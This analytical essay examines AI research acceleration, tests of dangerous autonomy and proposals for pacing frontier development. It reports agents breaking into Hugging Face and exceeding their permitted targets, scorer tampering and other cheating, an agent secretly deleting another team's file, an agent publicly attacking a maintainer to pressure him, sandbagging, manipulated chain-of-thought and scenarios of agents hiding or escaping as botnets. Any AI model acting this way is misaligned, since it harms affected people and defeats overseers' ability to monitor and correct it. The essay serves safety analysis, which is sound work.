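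EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. This roughly indicates how much research spending is moving from people to machines. OpenAI also estimated that work on safety and alignment, measured in working weeks, grew by 77% between January and September. It has proposed that all AI laboratories publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Halfway through METR's assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

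Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report commercially sensitive measurements to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry-wide totals published. They expect records of permissions and of researchers' time to be among the easiest to start with. Counting the errors that reviewers missed would take the most work, because someone has to re-examine the research.

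## Tests and incidents of dangerous autonomy

To act against the people responsible for it, an AI system would have to obtain money and computing power, keep itself running, pursue its aim through setbacks and prevent people from stopping it. It could be good at one of these tasks and hopeless at another, so research ability may have to come first for some of them but not others.

### Which parts have tests

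The first two parts have the most direct tests. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, obtaining a model's parameters, installing the model on new computers and keeping it there. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for the five best models in the third quarter of 2025. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto other computers and keep their access. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates on the institute's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, though AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

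Each of these tests covers only one component. AISI explains that a model probably can't replicate on its own unless it can do all the component tasks, and even then it might fail to combine them. Suppose replication takes four steps and a model has a 60% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent and the model gets one try, its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

More recent tests, reported by Zhou and Freeman (2026) in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, cover the whole process of self-replication. In these experiments, run at Anthropic with cheap household devices, small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if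 they keep improving at their past rate. Copies scattered over such devices would be hard to shut down because they couldn't all be switched off from one place. They would also spread slowly, taking days to double in number. At three days per doubling, one copy would take a month to become a thousand.

Simplified tests leave out most of the resistance a real system would meet. In Palisade Research's experiment, agents copied themselves by hacking other machines, but the researchers had deliberately made those machines vulnerable, as Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* points out.

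Most tests of persistence use assigned work with no opponent, such as repairing a broken program. Tests of long cyberattacks are somewhat closer to what a rogue system would face, because breaking in takes many steps, but they have generally lacked active defenders. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI has found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to sustain complex attacks over long periods.

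It is hardest to test whether people could stop a system, because that depends on the defenders as well as the model. AISI tests for some of the abilities a system would need to avoid being stopped, including deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the question more broadly at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. This conclusion is a judgment, not a test score. The companies could also redact their own information or withdraw without any announcement. The assessment is now nine months old, and METR did not expect its conclusion to hold for long.

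### Ability and willingness

A perfect score on the replication tests would not show that a model would spontaneously try to copy itself, and AISI had no evidence of such attempts when it published its results.

Tests of willingness give a model an opportunity to misbehave and record what it does. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested OpenAI's model in simulated hacking exercises, with the filters that normally block attacks switched off. Astra went beyond its permitted targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI, however, calls Astra better aligned than Sol. In its own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be correct, because a model's willingness to break rules may differ between ordinary programming and hacking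 exercises.

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic ran simulations with models from six developers, including its own, in which it deliberately looked for harmful behaviour. Anthropic also cites a case from outside the laboratory, in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected an AI agent's code and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The attack took almost no technical skill, so willingness to pressure people can appear in a system that could not survive on its own.

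### Cheating on ordinary tasks

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

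The table gives results for eight of the 20 models. The results for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the other four come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
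| Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan lists this test under loss of control, but the results are only weak evidence of wider aims. An agent can cheat just to finish its task, without gaining resources or resisting anyone. Cheating also depends heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Of the agents that had no earlier work by teammates to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. A fixed hidden aim would not easily explain so large a difference.

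*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the opposing view, that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Some evidence supports this. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70% versus 32%). InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. That is a reason to worry about how companies train models, but a cheating rate measured after release doesn't show whether the model learned to cheat during training, or whether more serious misbehaviour came with it.

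According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that cheating could become more harmful even if its rate stays the same, because more capable models may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat, and it regards its measured rates as lower bounds.

### The Hugging Face incident

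In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face.

AI research was only partly automated at the time. Judging by OpenAI's figures for March and October, its agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. AI could evidently take serious unauthorised action before it could replace a research staff. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for OpenAI and the world.

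How much more the incident proves is debatable, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often released models would compromise infrastructure, but a better guide to the risk inside laboratories, where companies test their newest models and have not always applied the safeguards that customers get.

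OpenAI had also set the model's goal, which was to solve a set of hacking problems. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American (*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*) that the AI had not gone rogue, because it had done what it was asked, though it had cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was the right word if it meant behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. He added that attacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to solve the task.

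Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replies that an assigned aim should not reassure anyone, because people who worry about misaligned AI have long expected it to follow its instructions in ways nobody wanted. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. The essay also uses Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, and it classes the July incident as misbehavior.

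The evidence about the agents' aims is mixed. Their aims had drifted some way from the assigned one but had not become a plan to escape. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Cotra (2026), writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer, not pursuing a long-term plan against people. But agents often helped one another when it did nothing for their own tasks, and some accepted a risk of failing so that the group could learn something. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped working on their own problems and were seeking access and information that might be useful to the group. Others refused to take part because they judged it unethical.

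The intrusion also ended within days. The models could run commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and by 16 July the company had contained the attack and announced it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company replaced the affected credentials and informed law enforcement. OpenAI noticed the activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day, and later isolated the research model mainly responsible. But warning signs had appeared almost eight weeks before the investigation began, when an agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. One team saw some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders of the later security response did not learn what it meant.

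Throughout, the agents ran on computing power that OpenAI paid for, and there is no evidence that they could have kept running without it. They were also persistent but often judged poorly what was worth doing. According to OpenAI, 93% of the test problems they discussed with one another came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Many agents had found the correct answer days earlier by cheating, but kept working because they wrongly believed the scorer would reject it. A system that spends days on work that gains it nothing would probably do badly if it had to pay for its own computers.

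Cotra accepts that the agents made little effort to hide from people, but finds this alarming. She thinks they could easily have hidden if people had been the ones they needed to fool, and that the next group might not give such a clear warning. She bases her forecast of a lasting rogue deployment by early 2027 on that possibility and on rapid gains in ability.

Two other organisations found smaller incidents that summer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking exercise. The institute contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude accessed real systems without permission. The rates are not comparable, because AISI deliberately gave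 its agents open internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic had also told Claude that the setting was simulated, so those six runs are weaker evidence that Claude would knowingly attack a real organisation.

### Where research ability has to come first

A system doesn't need to be a good researcher to obtain money and computing power or to copy itself onto poorly defended machines. Agents already make a profit in Vending-Bench's simulated year, and they lost money in real businesses because they lacked commercial skill. GLM-5.2 copied itself onto poorly defended machines in simplified tests, yet it passed only one of the 46 technical jobs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks AI research and self-replication as separate risk areas, and either can advance without the other.

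Pursuing an aim through setbacks is a less clear case. Cotra describes some of the agents' work in July as ambitious research and development, and they did find previously unknown security flaws, which is research of a kind. But an attempted break-in soon works or fails, as noted in the lower-bar argument, whereas it may take months to learn whether a decision about how to train the next model was right. The agents could attempt break-ins while people at OpenAI still made the decisions about training.

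Research ability matters most for resisting people over a long period. A rogue system that never improved would face newer models working for the defenders every few months. To keep up, it would need to do AI research itself or benefit from somebody else's. A hidden group of agents inside an AI company might benefit from the company's research, because the company would keep building better models. A system completely cut off from people would have to do its own research or fall behind. So a system probably needs research ability first only if it is to remain independent for long against defenders who keep improving, and it could do serious damage well before then.

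## What each order means for human control and safety strategy

People can steer AI only during the *window of control*, the time after a clear warning in which they can still notice and correct what AI systems do. Each order of arrival brings a different warning. The window's length depends on the gap between the two capabilities and on how fast research is going by then, so a gap that would take two years to close at today's pace may leave people much less than two years to respond.

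### How faster research shortens the window

Suppose that researchers working at the old pace would need 12 months to get from the first capability to the second. If AI doubles the pace, the gap lasts six months, and if AI triples it, four. People also need time to notice the warning and agree on a response, and faster research doesn't help a parliament or a board of directors to decide sooner. The time left to act is therefore

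W = G/m − r

where G is the gap in months at the old pace, m is how many times faster research now goes, and r is the response time. If the response takes three months, people have nine months left at the old pace, three at twice the pace and only one at three times the pace. Tripling the pace cuts the gap by two thirds but the usable time by eight ninths.

A three-month response time is plausible. In the July incident at Hugging Face, almost eight weeks passed between an agent's first unauthorised access to the internet and the start of OpenAI's investigation. If progress doubles in speed, eight weeks bring as much of it as sixteen used to. Outsiders start even later, because they usually hear about a model only when its developer releases it. Brinsa points out that if the model is already helping to build its successor by then, useful oversight has to happen before the release.

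The formula can overestimate or underestimate the gap. If the pace starts at twice the old rate and then doubles every six months, a 12-month gap lasts about four and a half months instead of six. But faster research shortens only the research part of the gap. If half of the 12 months is spent waiting for customers to react or factories to open, tripling the pace of research shortens the gap only to eight months. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before covers only well-specified tasks, so it is a poor guide to how long the waiting will take.

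Whether the pace keeps rising depends on a feedback loop that Davidson describes. Better AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which in turn produces better AI. He asks whether this loop could speed up even if companies got no more computing power.

Progress accelerates if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose each improvement takes 30% more effort than the last and makes AI good enough to double the research labour. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, with a weight of 0.5 each, doubling the labour alone multiplies the effort by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. The next improvement then takes 1.3/1.41, or about 0.92 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If experiments matter more and labour has a weight of only 0.3, doubling the labour multiplies the effort by 2^0.3, or about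 1.23. The next improvement then takes about 1.06 times as long, so progress slows even though AI does more of the work each time. If the first improvement took six months, the fifth would take about 4.3 months in the first case and 7.5 in the second.

METR's findings about Anthropic made Davidson think the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability had brought a large rise in labour. The findings also count against economists who expected a shortage of computing power to cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. But Davidson thinks the shortage could start to matter later, and some better methods may work only at a training scale that companies can't reach without more chips. He changed his mind only a little about the third stage. Someone who doubts that AI caused the recent acceleration should change their mind more, since progress must then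 have become easier for some other reason.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson is less sure it will compound. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is also too fast for people to handle. At those speeds, a gap that would otherwise last 12 months would last four to six.

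### If automated research comes first

If automated AI research arrives first, the warning signs appear inside a few companies, as agents succeed at longer research tasks and new models are ready sooner than planned. Nothing has to go wrong in public, so a government waiting for an accident might not see one before it is too late to act.

In return, people get a great deal of research labour from systems that still need supervision. A system that loses track of its aims after a few days is badly suited to a long deception, and its developers could set thousands of copies to work on making its successors safe. The success of the companies' plan to hand more safety research to AI depends on which research AI speeds up. If capabilities research goes m times as fast as before and safety research s times as fast, then before the second capability arrives people get

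S = G · s/m

months' worth of safety research, measured at the old pace. Take a 12-month gap that lasts four months because AI has tripled the pace of capabilities research. If AI has also tripled the pace of safety research, those four months bring a full year's worth of it. If safety research goes only one and a half times as fast, they bring six months' worth.

The AI safety researcher Jan Wehner tried to forecast which kind of research would speed up first. He chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors:

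- how good the feedback is
- how far the work relies on engineering instead of new insight
- how much data about the work exists
- how strong the economic incentive is
- how long the tasks are
- how much computing power the work needs
- how likely an AI with hidden aims is to do the work badly on purpose.

He then weighted the factors by importance and added up the scores. He concluded that AI would make most areas of capabilities research ten times as fast as today before it did the same for safety research.

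Compared with capabilities research, safety research's biggest disadvantage is slow feedback. An engineer can find out quickly whether a change made training cheaper, but a theorist may still not know after a year whether an idea about alignment was right. Companies also have more to gain financially from capabilities, and an AI with hidden aims has more reason to sabotage research that might expose them. An advantage of safety research is that it needs less computing power. Wehner gave a low score to one area of capabilities research, better algorithms for *pretraining* (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), because testing them takes so much computing power. Among the safety areas, he expected AI to speed up tests for dangerous capabilities and methods of controlling untrusted AI first, and alignment theory last.

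One reader replied that Wehner assumed progress in capabilities needs little taste or creativity, and gave two counterexamples: the invention of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and OpenAI's early experiments with scaling models up. Wehner agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if advanced AI came from a different approach. He also warned that the result depends heavily on his weights, and that a general advance could speed up all ten areas at almost the same time.

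The scores are one person's judgment after about a week's work, and they don't show how long safety research would lag behind. But METR's tests give some independent support to his point about feedback, since models did better at optimisation than at a safety research task, designing a new test of AI systems.

Faster safety research is also of little use if nobody can tell whether it is right. Supporters of the plan argue that judging research is easier than doing it. *Note on something from the superalignment section of Leopold Aschenbrenner’s recent blog* accepts this but doubts that the difference is big enough for the plan to work. Suppose a researcher needs ten days to write a good paper on alignment and two days to check one. If she has to check every paper herself, AI can multiply her output by five at most, however many papers it writes.

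The danger is greater if the AI fails on purpose. Companies look for this partly by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that this method was becoming less reliable. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and complete some complex tasks without writing any. A supervisor might then be unable to tell an honest failure from sabotage.

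Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers models deliberately underperforming by a small amount on many tasks. If the misalignment behind this is known, or appears only in some situations, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It is less confident about misalignment that is both hidden and present in everything a model does, but considers such misalignment very unlikely in the models it assessed.

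Wehner suggests several ways to improve the odds. A company could use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities, or promise a share of its computing power to automated safety research. Safety researchers could turn more of their problems into tasks that can be scored, and write detailed proposals so that AI needs fewer ideas of its own. He thinks speeding up safety research is more practical than slowing down capabilities research because people outside the companies can do much of it without anyone's agreement. But some of the tools they build would probably speed up capabilities research too.

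### If long-horizon agency comes first

If competent long-horizon agency arrives first, customers, competitors and journalists will notice many of the failures of agents that run businesses and manage long projects. AI research will continue at close to its old pace, so if automating it would take another 12 months at that pace, people will have about that long before it happens. They could use the time to investigate incidents, decide who is liable for an agent's actions, and restrict what agents may own or control.

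Safety researchers could also study agents that are already competent at long-horizon tasks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, extra time would help safety researchers more once competent agents exist than before.

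This opportunity is easy to waste. Amodei worries that people will dismiss the July incident because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, or will treat it as one company's failure. People could also get used to a series of small incidents. Businesses would come to rely on their agents, so by the time a legislature acted, withdrawing a faulty model might mean closing thousands of shops. Meanwhile, people would have to do most of the safety research themselves.

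The slow pace may also not last. If agency is most of what AI systems lack as researchers, as Epoch AI's argument about research suggests, competent agents will soon become competent researchers. People who had planned for a year of ordinary progress could find the pace doubling halfway through, so that the progress they expected over the remaining six months would take only three.

### If the gap is short or dangerous autonomy comes first

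Suppose the two capabilities would arrive three months apart at the old pace of research, but research is now going three times as fast. The gap then lasts one month. A response that starts when the first capability arrives and takes three months will be ready two months after the second arrives.

In that case, only measures already in place can help. Companies would need outside evaluators on site, staff with the authority to stop a training run, and a limit with a trigger everyone had already accepted. The trigger would have to depend on early signs, such as AI taking over decisions about experiments or agents repairing their own mistakes more often. But early signs can mislead, so companies might stop work on systems that would never have become dangerous, and after two or three false alarms they might refuse to stop again.

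If dangerous autonomy comes first, people may get a warning like the one in July, when agents left extensive evidence of what they had done. In September, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, or by March to September 2027, a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Cotra expected agents to be able to hide inside an AI company sooner, by about the end of February 2027. If they hid successfully, there would be no warning, and people might not discover the window until after it had closed.

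The best preparation for this order is ordinary security. Companies can limit what their agents can access and have other systems monitor them, and everyone else can fix weaknesses in their own computers. But controls inside a laboratory are useless against copies that have already left it. Automating safety research also becomes more dangerous, because some of the agents doing the research might be the ones that need monitoring.

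### What the companies' frameworks watch for

Each of the three companies has a framework that names levels of capability and the precautions they require. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered AI self-improvement at two levels. A model reached High if it helped each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It reached Critical if it could fully automate AI research, or if, for several months, the company made a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. That version listed long-range autonomy and self-replication as subjects for research but set no threshold for either.

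Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework distinguishes two levels of AI research capability, acceleration, in which AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past, and automation, in which AI can replace any Google team working to improve AI, at a similar cost. The September 2025 version also covers models that might be able to undermine human control. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google's published description of Gemini 4 Argon lists both research levels as not reached. FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance that Google will report reaching one by late 2027.

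Anthropic watches for both research acceleration and misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that the company leaves cyber risks out of its core threat models. This omission matters most if dangerous autonomy arrives before automated research, because the agents in the July incident got out by hacking.

| Company | Research level it watches for | Autonomy | What follows |
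|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | The research level is an early warning. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which outsiders have reviewed |
| OpenAI (April 2025 version) | High: AI as useful to each researcher as a mid-career engineer. Critical: full automation, or five times the pace of 2024 | A subject for research, with no threshold | High: strong security. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
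| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | Substantial acceleration, and separately the ability to replace any team working on AI | Ability to undermine human control | Stronger security and a documented argument that the risk is acceptable |

A company may still release a model that reaches the top level. According to Kahn, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra after rating its cybersecurity risk "critical". The research levels would not provide a warning if long-horizon agency came first, because an agent that could run a business for a year would not cross any of them.

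### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In August, Anthropic was less sure in private than in public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. However, Brinsa reports that it thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR suggested that describing the speedup as "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". By early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

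They disagree partly because the threshold can be read in more than one way. If AI must double the pace by itself, its estimated contribution of about 1.7 is too small. If the pace must double but AI only has to be the plausible main cause, Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold. Cotra's summary of the policy fits the second reading better. The baseline also matters. The threshold refers to Anthropic's *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, but METR compared the current pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period included slow stretches, METR's comparison makes the threshold look easier to meet than it is.

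Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. A warning threshold is not much use if the person responsible for it can't tell whether it has been crossed. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give someone the company did not choose a chance to examine the evidence it redacted.

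Models could cross the threshold without being dangerous. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Still, a warning has to come well before full automation, as METR explained when it criticised Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued there that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR objected that this argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, which could also add to the risk.

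If AI triples the pace of research at a laboratory where people still make every important decision, those people have a third of the time to test each model before the next one arrives. A dangerous fault could get past them even though AI has not replaced anyone. METR accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought the report had not shown it. The threshold Anthropic adopted in July resolves this objection in principle, because it depends on the pace of progress and does not require full automation.

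Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* gives another reason for such thresholds. Improvements in algorithms and data are hard to measure and control, and could make progress extremely fast just when companies most need to be careful.

### Slowing down

Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the companies agree on shared safety standards. He also wants the companies' frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

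Lifland and colleagues want more than this, and sooner. They expect SAR in 2027 and think companies are not on track to align it, so they call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They think a misaligned SAR that built its own successors would leave people in an extremely bad position.

Others want to limit the pace without stopping. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when a country or group of countries develops AI above a specified level of capability. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools pacing would require.

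Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that legislation also include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

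If research is twice as fast as it used to be, a limit that restored the old pace would lengthen a six-month gap to 12 months. A one-year pause would lengthen it to 18 months if companies stopped all AI research. If they stopped training large models but kept improving their methods, they could make up much of the lost progress soon after the pause ended.

### What pacing would have to measure

One participant in a debate quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* liked the idea of a speed limit for AI but had no idea how to measure the speed. In November, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on a series of limits based on *pretraining loss* and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone.

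Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he published Anthropic's loss curve to help. Loss is a good predictor of how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three problems with using it as a limit.

First, loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the next stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137. A minimum loss of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

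Companies could also shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic also points out that companies could spend the waiting time looking for better training methods, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

Kaplan therefore wants to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these measures with OpenAI and others. It has also proposed publishing how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Companies measure loss with their own code, so for now outsiders can compare only how fast loss falls at each company.

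These measures suit the research-first order best. A test of how well models evade monitoring would also give some warning of dangerous autonomy. But none of the measures directly tests whether an agent can run an open-ended project for months, so a pacing agreement that relied on them could miss long-horizon agency if it arrived first.

### Objections to slowing down

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing quickly is that people need much smarter models to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, since the proposed answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument is sound only if defenders can't do the work with the models they already have, or if each new model helps them more than it helps attackers. Whether existing models are enough depends largely on which order comes true. They can help people secure their computers against escaped agents,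 but solving alignment for a SAR may take better researchers than any existing model.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A limit that fixed the present ranking would benefit that company. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, whose companies are behind, also responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Karpf's objection mainly supports letting governments and outside evaluators decide whether companies have kept their promises.

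Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland and colleagues answer that racing doesn't keep advanced AI from those states either. If American companies train a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the method, and maybe the model too. Whether to slow down therefore depends on how much China relies on stolen work. If China could build a SAR just as quickly by itself, the United States would lose its lead by pausing alone. If it couldn't, an American slowdown while companies improved their security would slow China too.

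Enforcement is another difficulty. *AI pause will likely backfire*, from an older debate, warns that a world government strong enough to enforce a global ban could become a permanent tyranny. Another participant in that debate thought that even monitoring an immediate pause was impossible. Both objections are weaker against Amodei's first two steps, which put evaluators inside a few companies in democratic countries. They are much stronger against the third, because an agreement with authoritarian governments would need a way to check that they were complying.

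The table gives a judgment on whether each strategy could work in time under each order. A strategy gets "Yes" in the last column if it would help under at least three of the four orders.

| Strategy | Research first | Agency first | Both together | Dangerous autonomy first | Works under several orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have AI do the safety research | Yes, if safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research | No, AI can't do enough of it yet | Too little time | Risky, because hidden agents could sabotage it | No |
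| Learn from incidents, then legislate | No, there may be few public incidents | Yes | Too slow | Only if people notice the agents early | No |
| Set thresholds for the pace of research | Yes | No, the pace has hardly changed | Yes, if the response is ready | No | Two of the four |
| Restrict and monitor agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until copies escape | **Yes** |
| Put outside evaluators inside AI companies | Yes | Partly, since many agents work elsewhere | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
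| Agree on pacing limits in advance | Yes | Yes, if the limits cover open-ended work | Yes | Yes, if the limits cover hacking and evading monitoring | **Yes** |
| Call a pause after a clear warning | Only if companies disclose the warning | Yes | Too late | Only if the warning is visible | No |
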